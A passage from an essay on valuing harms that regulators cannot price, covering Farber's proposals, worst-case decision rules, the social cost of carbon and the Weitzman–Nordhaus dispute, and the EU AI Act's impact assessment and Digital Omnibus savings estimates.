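The duty would cover catastrophes thought unlikely, provided that the analysis rests on credible evidence and not "pure conjecture". At a minimum, the agency would describe several scenarios and any evidence about which is most likely.

Farber adapted the text from federal rules on environmental impact statements because agencies and courts already knew how to apply them. In 2003 a federal appeals court overturned approval of new railway lines to coal mines partly because the agency had not discussed the air pollution from burning the extra coal. The company building the lines had called the effect too speculative, but the judges said an agency must discuss an effect whose nature is foreseeable even if its extent is not. A court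 might be less demanding now, after the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah oil railway.

Farber's wording would make a blank much harder to overlook, because an agency would have to explain why it left the blank and give the evidence about what the missing value might be. Officials would still have to decide how much weight to give the outcome, and Farber thinks it is reasonable to leave that judgement to them. Companies already describe important uncertainties to investors in words and let investors judge them. But investors who judge badly lose their own money, while an official who plays down a remote disaster will usually have left office before it happens.

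### Rules that do not need the sum

Sinden prefers standards that rely on "the information we have rather than the information we wish we had." A feasibility standard requires the greatest protection that an industry can achieve and afford. To set one, regulators need to know what the equipment does and what it costs, and they usually have that information. EPA set its 2001 standard for cooling water at new power stations this way.

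The objection to feasibility standards is that affordability has nothing to do with the size of the harm. A very profitable industry might have to spend $500 million to prevent a few mild illnesses, while a struggling one could keep a process that kills its workers because it couldn't afford to change. Masur and Posner oppose such standards, and have written that once prices are available, cost-benefit decisions become "relatively automatic". But Sinden's count shows that the prices are seldom all available. A feasibility standard will make some bad trade-offs, and without an estimate of the benefits nobody will know which ones.

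A health-based standard sets a limit that protects health, whatever the cost. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set air quality standards this way, with a margin of safety. This approach requires no dollar values, but it does require a dose-response curve, so it can't address a harm that nobody has studied. It also assumes that some level above zero is safe. If no such level exists, as seems to be the case for fine particles, regulators have to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and they may consider cost without saying so.

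Farber suggests using statutes more modestly, as tiebreakers. When the balance of costs and benefits is uncertain, an agency could follow the preference Congress has expressed. The Prison Rape Elimination Act calls for "zero-tolerance" of rape in prisons, which is a reason to choose stricter rules in a close case. But Congress also wanted to limit what the standards cost prisons. Statutory aims are often too broad to show how much a rule should cost, and they may conflict.

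The last approach is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. It doesn't need probabilities, but it does need some idea of how large the unpriced harm could be. Suppose that harm in the three-option example could be anywhere from zero to $300 million a year, and that at $300 million the lenient version would prevent $20 million of it, the middle version $90 million and the strict version $260 million. Adding the reported net benefits gives the outcomes below, in millions of dollars a year.

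| Option | Outcome if the unpriced harm is zero | Outcome if it is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −300 |
| Lenient | 20 | −260 |
| Middle | 10 | −200 |
| Strict | −60 | −100 |

The strict version has the smallest worst-case loss, at 100. An official who treated the blank as zero would look only at the middle column and choose the lenient version.

An official can also give some weight to the best case, an approach that decision theorists call α-maxmin. Each option's score is α times its worst outcome plus (1 − α) times its best, where α runs from 0 to 1 and a higher value is more pessimistic. For these figures, the lenient version scores highest if α is below about 0.14, the middle version if it is between about 0.14 and 0.41, and the strict version if it is above about 0.41. Farber likes this method because it requires analysts to describe the extremes and officials to state how cautious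 they are being. When every plausible benefit is on the same side of the break-even point, the method gives the same answer as break-even analysis.

The method's weakness is that very unlikely outcomes can control the decision. The strict version of the rule has the least bad worst case whether the chance of a harm of 300 is one in two or one in a million, and at one in a million it would almost certainly waste 60 a year. The method also gives an advantage to whoever describes the most frightening scenario. Farber acknowledges that interest groups might exaggerate, and industry could exaggerate the costs of a strict rule. Regulators would need a way to decide which scenarios belong in the table, and without probabilities they can only judge how credible the evidence for each one is.

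## Climate models that left catastrophe out of the damage estimate

The social cost of carbon is the best-known attempt to price a harm that might be catastrophic. A group of US agencies first published a shared figure in 2010, two years after a federal court ruled that the value of cutting carbon dioxide is not zero. The models behind it covered ordinary losses, such as poorer harvests, much better than mass migration or the collapse of an ice sheet. Economists have argued since then about whether this gap misled officials or just made the first estimate low.

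### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to dollars

Economists calculate the figure with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins a simplified climate to a simplified economy. They take four steps:

- Project population, output and emissions over the next few centuries.
- Estimate how much those emissions will warm the planet.
- Convert the warming into lost income or welfare, using a formula called the damage function.
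- Discount each future year's loss to its value today.

Analysts estimate the social cost of carbon by running a climate model twice, once as it stands and once with an extra tonne of emissions, and taking the difference in total losses.

For a rough calculation, suppose the yearly loss, as a share of world output, is 0.0032 × *T*², where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius, so that 2.5 degrees costs 2 per cent. At 2 degrees, damage rises by 1.28 per cent of output per degree, or $1.28 trillion a year in a $100 trillion economy. One tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about half a trillionth of a degree, so it does about 64 cents of damage a year. If that damage grows by 1 per cent a year forever, along with the economy, its present value is 0.64/(*r* − 0.01), where *r* is the discount rate. The present value is $32 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $64 at 2 per cent.

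### What the early models priced

The agencies combined results from three models: FUND, PAGE and DICE (built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus). *Omitted Damages* (Howard 2014) lists what each left out. Two environmental groups helped to fund Howard's post at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, so he had some reason to look for omissions that would raise the damage estimate.

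| How the modellers treated the harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Priced | Heating and cooling, average crop and timber yields, land lost to the sea, coastal storms, heat illness, malaria |
| Priced in part, or in some models only | Species loss, damage to ecosystems, rapid sea level rise, methane from thawing permafrost |
| Mostly left out | Wildfire, ocean acidification, food price spikes, work lost to heat, violent conflict, mass migration, unknown catastrophes |

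Howard wrote that the studies behind the figure were "effectively valuing" the omitted harms "at zero", and he called the government's central estimate a lower bound. Most of the harms in the last row were missing because no economist had produced a sound estimate of them. Conflict is an extreme case, because an economist would have to predict how many more people would fight over food and water before pricing the result.

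Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a small further change makes part of the climate system shift abruptly, often irreversibly, as when an ice sheet begins to disintegrate. Some modellers left them out. Chris Hope, who built PAGE, found in 2013 that tipping points alone could affect the social cost of carbon as much as economic damage does.

Modellers did price some gains, such as faster plant growth from extra carbon dioxide. The economist Richard Tol found evidence in 2009 that warming of up to 2.2 degrees might benefit the world overall. Howard's list contains only harms, but the missing gains would have to be very large for him to be wrong that the models underestimate damage.

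### Damage at temperatures nobody has studied

Economists had some evidence about small amounts of warming. A table in slides by Wagner (2014) gives average damage of 1 per cent of world output at 2 degrees and 4 per cent at 4 degrees, then has question marks from 4.5 degrees upwards. Modellers estimated the damage at higher temperatures by extending the curve.

Most of the models used a quadratic formula, in which damage grows with the square of the temperature. Nordhaus defended this choice in The Week's *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*, arguing that a quadratic fits the available estimates better than a linear or higher-order formula. But few of those estimates cover warming above 2.5 degrees, as he acknowledged in a discussion draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. A good fit at 2 degrees is therefore hardly any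 evidence about damage at 10 degrees.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman preferred an exponential formula, which fits equally well at low temperatures. He admitted in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that he couldn't prove it was better, but said nobody could disprove it either. If both formulas give a loss of 2 per cent at 2.5 degrees, they compare as follows.

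| Warming | Loss of consumption, quadratic | Loss of consumption, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2% | 2% |
| 5°C | 8% | 8% |
| 10°C | 25% | 28% |
| 20°C | 57% | 73% |

Even the exponential losses look small at 10 degrees, given that Weitzman thought such warming could bring mass extinction and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. The modellers' assumptions about growth make them look smaller still. If consumption per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year for 200 years, it will be about twenty times as high as today. Losing a quarter of that would still leave people about fifteen times as rich as they are now, even though farming might no longer be possible in many of the places where people live.

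In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* (2013), the British economist Nicholas Stern argued that economists' assumptions about growth, damage and risk come close to assuming outright that climate change will have modest effects. He also thought that climate scientists understate the risks because they omit processes that are hard to model, so the economists were adding a second underestimate to the first.

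Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, went further and called the models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He said that the damage formulas had no basis in theory or data, that the choice of discount rate was arbitrary but greatly affected the result, and that the models give no information about catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the social cost of carbon. Howard considers the models' estimate of that cost too low but still informative. If Pindyck is right, the estimate carries very little information, and officials would be mistaken to treat it even as a lower bound.

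Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of up to 5 per cent, which the UN's climate panel calls "extremely unlikely". On that estimate, an analyst who planned only for likely outcomes would leave out that share of the loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He averaged the upper ends of 22 published studies and estimated about a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds 7 degrees and about a 1 per cent chance that it exceeds 10.

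Weitzman then allowed for the carbon that warming releases from thawing soils. In a standard formula, sensitivity equals 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* measures how strongly warming feeds on itself. A study of ice cores suggested that the released carbon adds 0.067 to *g*. This raises a sensitivity of 3 degrees only to 3.6, but raises 7 degrees to 11.5 and 10 degrees to 22.6. He rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 degrees and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20, and called them crude ballpark numbers that were not hard science.

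His theorem is more general than these numbers. It combines three ideas:

- An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the formula economists commonly use, with a typical value for risk aversion, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. As consumption approaches zero, that value rises without limit.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be on a bell curve with a known spread. Statisticians call the result a fat tail.
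- To get an expected value, the analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. With a fat enough tail, the values rise faster than the probabilities fall, so the sum never settles.

Suppose the chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level is 1 in 100, to a hundredth 1 in 1,000, and to a thousandth 1 in 10,000. In those cases an extra dollar would be worth 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times as much as today. Multiplying each value by its chance gives 1, 10 and 100. If the pattern continues, each step adds ten times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. If the chances fell a thousandfold at each step, the products would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would settle at about 1.11. The theorem depends entirely on which of these patterns the chances of extreme losses follow.

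More data can't settle how likely a climate catastrophe is, because disasters on this scale have not happened. Weitzman proved that the tail of the probability distribution stays fat after any finite number of observations. Strictly speaking, the amount that people today should be willing to give up to guarantee their descendants one more unit of consumption is what has no limit. He used that amount as an indicator of how much the uncertainty costs.

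An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor. Weitzman set his floor using a number like the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilisation, which expresses how much consumption a society would give up to lower the risk of its own end. For a single person, the equivalent is roughly 100 times yearly consumption. Weitzman calculated that if the number is 1,000 and civilisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending, society should be willing to give up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk. By the same formula, the answer is 33 per cent if the number is 100 and about 5 per cent if it is 10. The result depends heavily on this number, which nobody has a way to measure.

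Weitzman wrote that he didn't know how much more caution his theorem justified, and that cost-benefit analysis might still give useful information. He didn't recommend spending 83 per cent of consumption on the climate, but he wanted economists who ignored the tail to explain why it didn't matter.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk, and only if near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. He thought the last assumption had absurd consequences, such as requiring society to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision was 1 in 10^1,000,000.

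He also looked for evidence about the tail:

- Ice cores from Antarctica cover 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison of the two overstates climate sensitivity. Nordhaus took the overstated figure as an upper limit and suggested ruling out anything above about 12 degrees.
- He collected output data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the ten-year periods he examined. From the way these collapses thinned out as they got larger, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if people's aversion to risk was about twice the usual estimate.

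The country data are weaker evidence than they look. A country that collapses can still receive aid, trade with its neighbours and send refugees abroad, but none of this is possible if the whole world collapses. For the largest falls, the tail was fatter and the estimate much less certain, and most of those observations came from Liberia.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus used the same formula for risk aversion in all his models. If that formula gives absurd results at the extremes, Nordhaus's results also depend on a choice he can't defend there. A ceiling on warming also doesn't put a ceiling on the damage, since nobody knows what 12 degrees would do.

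They also disagreed about the 22 studies. Nordhaus said that averaging the upper ends of separate studies exaggerates the tail, because combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists would see them as rival models, which don't combine that way. Scientists have since narrowed the range, and in 2021 the UN's climate panel judged that climate sensitivity very likely lies between 2 and 5 degrees. That makes Weitzman's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds 7 degrees look too high. No comparable research has been possible on the damage that extreme warming would do.

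Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy. Even if the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, the benefit of a rule depends on how much the rule reduces the chance of that catastrophe. For example, if nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the budget for asteroid defence.

I think the infinity is the least important part of the dispute.

Nordhaus distinguishes cases where the estimate never settles as rarer events are included from cases where the tail changes the estimate a lot but it does settle. His example is a building code that keeps houses away from an earthquake fault. As planners allow for ever rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may soon stop growing, or it may grow a good deal before it stops. Climate change could easily be a case of the second kind, with a finite damage estimate far higher than the official figure. This can happen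 without fat tails. If the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Both men saw the problem beyond climate change. Weitzman listed pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems among possible catastrophes, though he thought climate change more pressing, and Nordhaus mentioned asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

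### From $24 to $190

The official US figure rose about eightfold in thirteen years.

| Published | Year of emission | Discount rate | Central figure per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2015 | 3% | $24 |
| 2013 | 2015 | 3% | $37 |
| 2021 (interim) | 2020 | 3% | $51 |
| 2023 (EPA) | 2020 | 2% | $190 |

The first two figures are in 2007 dollars and the last two in 2020 dollars. Howard attributes the 2013 rise entirely to newer versions of the three models, because the agencies kept their method and discount rates the same. The first Trump administration then counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the figure to less than $10. The Biden administration restored the global figure in 2021 and adjusted it for inflation, so the $51 reflected little new research.

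EPA's 2023 estimate was a much bigger change. The agency replaced the old damage functions with three new, equally weighted ones, as the code for its report *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* shows. Two of them add up damage by sector, one for countries and the other for smaller regions. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the report a "huge advance" and noted that EPA had followed all the short-term recommendations of an expert committee on climate damages but only some of the longer-term ones.

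Mondaq's *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions* attributed the increase in EPA's draft largely to a lower discount rate and better science, without dividing it between them. A rough division is possible because both sets of estimates include a figure at a 2.5 per cent discount rate, $76 in the 2021 set and $120 in EPA's. The $44 difference, about a third of the total $139 increase, came from new modelling of population, emissions and warming as well as damage. The other $95 came from lowering the discount rate, $25 for the step from 3 to 2.5 per cent and $70 for the step from 2.5 to 2. The split is approximate, partly because EPA let its discount rate vary with economic growth.

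New modelling accounts for more of the increase over the whole period since 2010. It raised the figure by 54 per cent in 2013 and 58 per cent in 2023, multiplying it by about 2.4 in total. The lower discount rate also multiplied it by about 2.4, and inflation and the later year of emission explain the rest.

A lower discount rate gives more weight to distant harms, but only to those already in the model. EPA's sector-by-sector estimates cover effects that economists had the data to study, such as heat deaths, crops, energy use and coastal flooding. Conflict, mass migration and most tipping points are still largely missing, so EPA's social cost of carbon rose mainly because the agency measured ordinary damage better and discounted it less.

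### A low price or no price

Whether the early figures did harm depends on what officials would have done without them. Suppose three measures would cut emissions at $20, $60 and $150 a tonne and have no other benefits. If carbon is valued at zero, all three fail a cost-benefit test. At $24, $37 or $51 a tonne, only the first passes, and at $190 all three pass. The low figures would have justified the $20 measure but given officials a reason to reject the other two.

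Howard, who documented the omissions, still wanted agencies to use the $37 estimate because he thought counting some of the damage was better than assuming there was none. He asked OMB to state the downward bias more clearly. Revesz, Howard and colleagues (2014), including the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, argued that a price lets governments compare the damage with the cost of preventing it. The estimate also gave researchers something specific to correct, and their corrections raised it.

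Pindyck's worry about false precision is harder to dismiss. The agencies published a range, and its top figure was meant to represent worse-than-expected damage. But they took that figure from the upper end of the same models' results, so it couldn't include catastrophes that the modellers had left out. An official who assumed the range covered the worst case would have been wrong.

Without a dollar figure, officials could still have weighed climate effects in words. But NHTSA had counted carbon neither in dollars nor in words in its truck standards, and since the May 2025 memorandum, agencies have again left carbon unpriced in most rules.

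The agencies could also have published a break-even figure for the omitted harms. With carbon at $37 a tonne, a measure costing $60 a tonne is worth taking if the omitted harms come to at least $23 a tonne. Hope's finding that tipping points might matter as much as economic damage suggests that $23 was plausible, though the finding came from a single model. Officials would still have had to judge whether the omitted harms were that large, but they would have known the threshold.

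## What official analyses of AI rules priced and left unpriced

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it priced the burden on business, down to the paperwork for a single AI system, but none of the harm it wanted the law to prevent. Early climate models, by contrast, priced part of the damage from climate change.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that develops a high-risk system must use suitable training data, document how the system works, explain its limits to users, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it.

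### The price of compliance

The European Commission took the cost figures in its *Impact Assessment* (2021) from a study it had commissioned from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The researchers estimated the working time each requirement would take for an average AI system and multiplied it by an average hourly wage. They assumed such a system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per system | In the Commission's total? |
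|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No |

The first three costs come to €10,780. The Commission assumed companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It then took the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion, and calculated that compliance would cost about €3 billion if the rules covered every system. It guessed that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk, so its final estimate was €100 million to €500 million. Checks by outside assessors, which only some systems would need, added around €100 million.

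Each extra percentage point in that guess adds about €30 million to the total. The Commission acknowledged that it couldn't be precise because lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

The Commission called these figures a maximum, because a company that already meets a requirement pays nothing extra for it. But it had left out two of the five costs, accuracy and oversight. Leaving out accuracy is defensible, since any company has to make a product that works. The Commission estimated that oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year wherever a system needed it, but excluded this from the total because users would pay it rather than suppliers. That is harder to defend, because the Commission argued elsewhere in the assessment that it makes no economic difference which of them has to comply, since developers pass their costs on.

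The omitted cost of oversight is large. €65 billion would buy about 382,000 systems at €170,000 each, and 19,000 to 57,000 of them would be high-risk. If each high-risk system had one user who needed to oversee it, oversight would cost roughly €100 million to €460 million a year, nearly as much as the compliance costs that the Commission counted. This cost would recur for as long as people used the systems.

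### Benefits that the Commission called impossible to calculate

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives a range of €100 million to €500 million in its answer about costs, but no figures in its answer about benefits. The Commission expected the rules to reduce the risks of death, injury and damage from AI in products and services, and to make discrimination by AI systems less likely.

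The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments before publication, included the summary tables from a late draft in its opinion. The Commission's staff filled in the amounts column of the benefits table as follows.

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
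| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

According to a note in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), "not directly quantifiable" means that someone could in theory calculate the amount with much more data or many assumptions. "Not quantifiable" means "impossible to calculate", as with the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. EPA never gave a reason like this in the analyses that Sinden reviewed.

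This reason is plausible for some rights but not for safety, which the Commission's staff put in the same row. AI accidents injure people as other accidents do, and economists have put prices on deaths and injuries for decades. The Commission lacked an estimate of how many accidents the rules would prevent, and that gap belongs in the "not directly quantifiable" category. Even for discrimination, court damages would give a rough price for some cases.

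The Commission did cite an earlier analysis suggesting that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the EU's output and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national measures. The output figure is hundreds of times the estimated yearly cost. It doesn't appear in the draft's table of benefits or executive summary, probably rightly, since it concerned a broader idea than this law. Subtracting the costs from it would have produced a very large net benefit that didn't account for effects on safety or rights.

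The Board rejected the first draft in December 2020 and approved the second in early 2021. Its objections about figures all concerned costs. It said the first draft didn't show clearly how large the costs were for the systems the law would cover, and the second didn't justify its cost estimates or give their sources. It didn't ask for a figure for any benefit. The Board may have agreed that nobody could produce one, but it pressed for better figures only where figures already existed.

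### Choosing with plus signs

The Commission compared five options but did not calculate net benefits for any of them. It rated each from "0" (no better than doing nothing) to "+++" (much better) on several criteria. Its ratings, put into words, and its costs were as follows.

| | Voluntary label | Separate rules for specific problems | Rules for high-risk AI | The same, plus voluntary codes for other AI | Rules for all AI |
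|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compliance cost in 2025 | Up to €3 billion | No estimate | €100–500 million | €100–500 million, plus voluntary costs | About €3 billion |

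The Commission chose the fourth option without calculating net benefits, so it did not count the unquantified benefits as zero. Under the test that American critics complain about, it would have counted them as zero against costs of up to €600 million and rejected the law.

The missing numbers could still have affected how strict the law was. Rules for all AI scored highest on safety and rights, but the Commission rejected them as disproportionate. With outside checks included, they would have cost about €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion more in 2025 than rules for high-risk AI alone, and the Commission judged that they would bring "no or only small additional benefits". That judgement is reasonable, because the extra systems were by definition those it thought less dangerous. Deciding which uses counted as high-risk was harder, and scores made of plus signs didn't help with that. In its first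 opinion, the Board had asked the Commission to justify its list of high-risk systems and to consider alternatives.

A break-even figure would have been easy to calculate. The chosen option would cost up to €600 million in 2025, or about €1.30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. With oversight, the cost would be less than €2.50 each. Many people would probably pay that for fewer unsafe or discriminatory systems. But Farber's warning about how analysts frame such questions applies here. The same cost comes to between €6,000 and €14,500 for each high-risk system, depending on whether it needs an outside assessor, and it is much less obvious that documenting one more system prevents that much harm.

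### Thirty-one billion euros

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published a much higher estimate. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. Newspapers converted the first figure to dollars, as in the headline of ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021). (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is the Center's parent organisation.)

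*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a September reply from the researchers who did the Commission's supporting study, said that Mueller had taken their estimate that compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system and had probably multiplied it by all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The figures fit this explanation. The five costs in the first table add up to €29,277, which is 17 per cent of €170,000. The higher of the two investment forecasts that the Commission printed comes to €182 billion over those five years, and 17 per cent of that is €30.9 billion.

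CEPS objected that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which its study had assumed to be 10 per cent of the total. It also objected that the 17 per cent applies in full only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. The table shows how the €31 billion changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment, higher forecast | €30.9 billion |
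| 17% of the 10% that is high-risk, higher forecast | €3.1 billion |
| 17% of the 10% that is high-risk, lower forecast | €1.3 billion |
| The Commission's 4–5% of the 5–15% that is high-risk, higher forecast | €0.4 billion to €1.4 billion |

CEPS was right that €31 billion "grossly exaggerates" the cost. The estimate treated the 17 per cent as a share of total AI investment, an easy mistake to make, and one that also appears in DataGuidance's trade-press notice, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

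Mueller also argued that sectors making up 35 per cent of the economy were high-risk. CEPS replied that the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. Even with Mueller's 35 per cent, the Commission's method gives about €1 billion for 2025, roughly a sixth of the yearly average under the €31 billion estimate.

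He had a better case on one cost that the Commission left out. Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for checking their own work. CEPS had estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The setup cost alone is about 30 to 50 times the €6,000 to €7,000 in the Commission's total. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

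That is likely to be true of a company that makes medical devices, but less likely of a start-up selling software that ranks job applicants. For the start-up, the Commission in effect counted a cost of up to €330,000 as zero. Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had excluded some categories of cost that the supporting study included, and that readers should treat the two as separate sources. CEPS complained that Mueller had confused the two.

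Opponents of the law then used the highest version of this cost as if it were typical. Mueller said in a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a typical smaller firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000, apparently by adding the €330,000 and the €71,400. Voss (2022), a paper by a German member of the European Parliament, argued that complying would cut the profits of an average smaller company by 40 per cent. The paper assumed €10 million in turnover and a 10 per cent profit margin, so a 40 per cent fall is €400,000. A company that already had a quality management system would pay a small fraction of that.

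Mueller's total also left out some costs and all benefits. ITIF's summary of the study, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), listed "additional unquantifiable costs", such as investors avoiding European start-ups and entrepreneurs moving abroad. It put no value on any harm that the law might prevent. The dispute between Mueller and CEPS was therefore entirely about costs. CEPS could show that Mueller's figure was at least ten times too high, but it had no benefit figure to compare with the corrected one.

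Industry groups still publish cost estimates. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is slightly more than the Commission estimated the rules would cost if they applied to every AI system.

### What the Digital Omnibus would save

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks. The Commission published a staff document instead of a full impact assessment, and the document estimated how much businesses and public authorities would save.

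Some estimates in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) are very precise. One measure would end companies' duty to register AI systems in an EU database when the systems are used in a high-risk area but the company has concluded that they aren't high-risk. The staff started with 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that a third of them develop it, that a tenth of those provide high-risk systems, and that a fifth of those could claim the exemption. The remaining 1,485 companies would each save two and a half hours at €40 an hour, or €148,500 a year in total.

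Ending the registration duty would save €100 per company. Registration lets regulators and the public see which companies have exempted themselves, and the staff put no figure on losing that. On a break-even test, ending the duty is worthwhile only if being able to check a company's exemption is worth less than €100 a year. That makes the proposal look doubtful, but a reader who saw only the list of savings would have no reason to question it.

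The savings from all the AI measures came to between €297 million and €433 million. Eunews (2025) reported that one of them, simpler documentation and other concessions for smaller companies, would save at least €225 million a year. In 2021 the Commission had estimated that complying with all the high-risk rules would cost €100 million to €500 million in 2025. The Commission said the amendments were technical and left the requirements unchanged, so it is hard to see how one set of concessions could save so much. The two figures may cover different costs. The 2021 total may also have been too low, as Mueller argued, though by much less than he claimed.

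The staff estimated that the whole Omnibus would save businesses up to €1.34 billion a year plus €1.04 billion once, or about €5 billion over three years. The €5 billion figure entered public debate. The staff wrote that the package would save "at least" that much by 2029, but the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), published the same day, said it could save "up to" €5 billion.

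Some readers then treated the projected €5 billion in savings as coming from the AI measures alone. In a statement on the AI part of the Omnibus, the German AI Association (2026) wrote that the figure reflected "the genuine scale of the problem". Most of the €5 billion comes from changes to other laws. Even if the whole €433 million recurred every year, the AI measures would save about €1.3 billion by 2029.

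### Sixteen months without the rules

The proposal's most important change was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. They would apply up to 16 months later than planned, depending on when technical standards were ready, according to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). Companies would use those standards to show that they comply.

The Commission's staff accepted that the delay could postpone the benefits for fundamental rights. They weighed that loss against the risk that applying the rules on time would be "practically not feasible or extremely costly", and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". They gave no figure for either side in that passage, so they weren't weighing an unquantified benefit against a quantified cost. But they needed figures to support their conclusion. If the rules are worth their cost, a delay is a net loss to society unless missing standards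 would make compliance much more expensive for those 16 months, and the staff didn't say how much more expensive it would be.

The staff treated safety less carefully. They wrote that the changes would not affect the law's safety benefits, because the rules would still cover the same systems and impose the same requirements. But the safety rules were delayed too, and if a rule prevents accidents, starting it 16 months later allows some of them to happen. The staff had recognised this effect of delay on rights, and on social benefits such as less discrimination, which they thought the new timetable could "slightly delay".

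The staff treated the unpriced effects on business very differently. They said they could not put a figure on several of the savings, and concluded that the true benefit was probably higher than their estimate. They also had no complete figure for the cost of adapting to the changes, but expected it to be small. They therefore adjusted the business total upwards in words, while the delay in protecting rights had no total to adjust. The staff did not treat the missing savings as zero, which is the opposite of what critics of cost-benefit analysis usually describe.

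Companies and business associations sent 63 per cent of the 512 responses to the Commission's call for evidence, and non-governmental organisations sent 9 per cent. Large companies generally wanted the high-risk rules delayed, and almost all the non-governmental organisations opposed a delay. Companies can also supply figures more easily, because they know what they spend on compliance, whereas a person rejected by a hiring system may never learn that one was used.

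The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the Commission for proposing the package without a comprehensive assessment and called the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a European Parliament committee, separated changes that only cut paperwork from those that altered safeguards. The hours saved are close to the whole effect of removing a duplicate form, but they don't include the effects of losing a safeguard.

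In June 2026, nine civil society groups published EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which called the changes a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked the Parliament to reject the deal lawmakers had negotiated. It didn't offer its own estimate of what the delay would cost the public, which would have been difficult to produce because nobody had measured what the rules would achieve.

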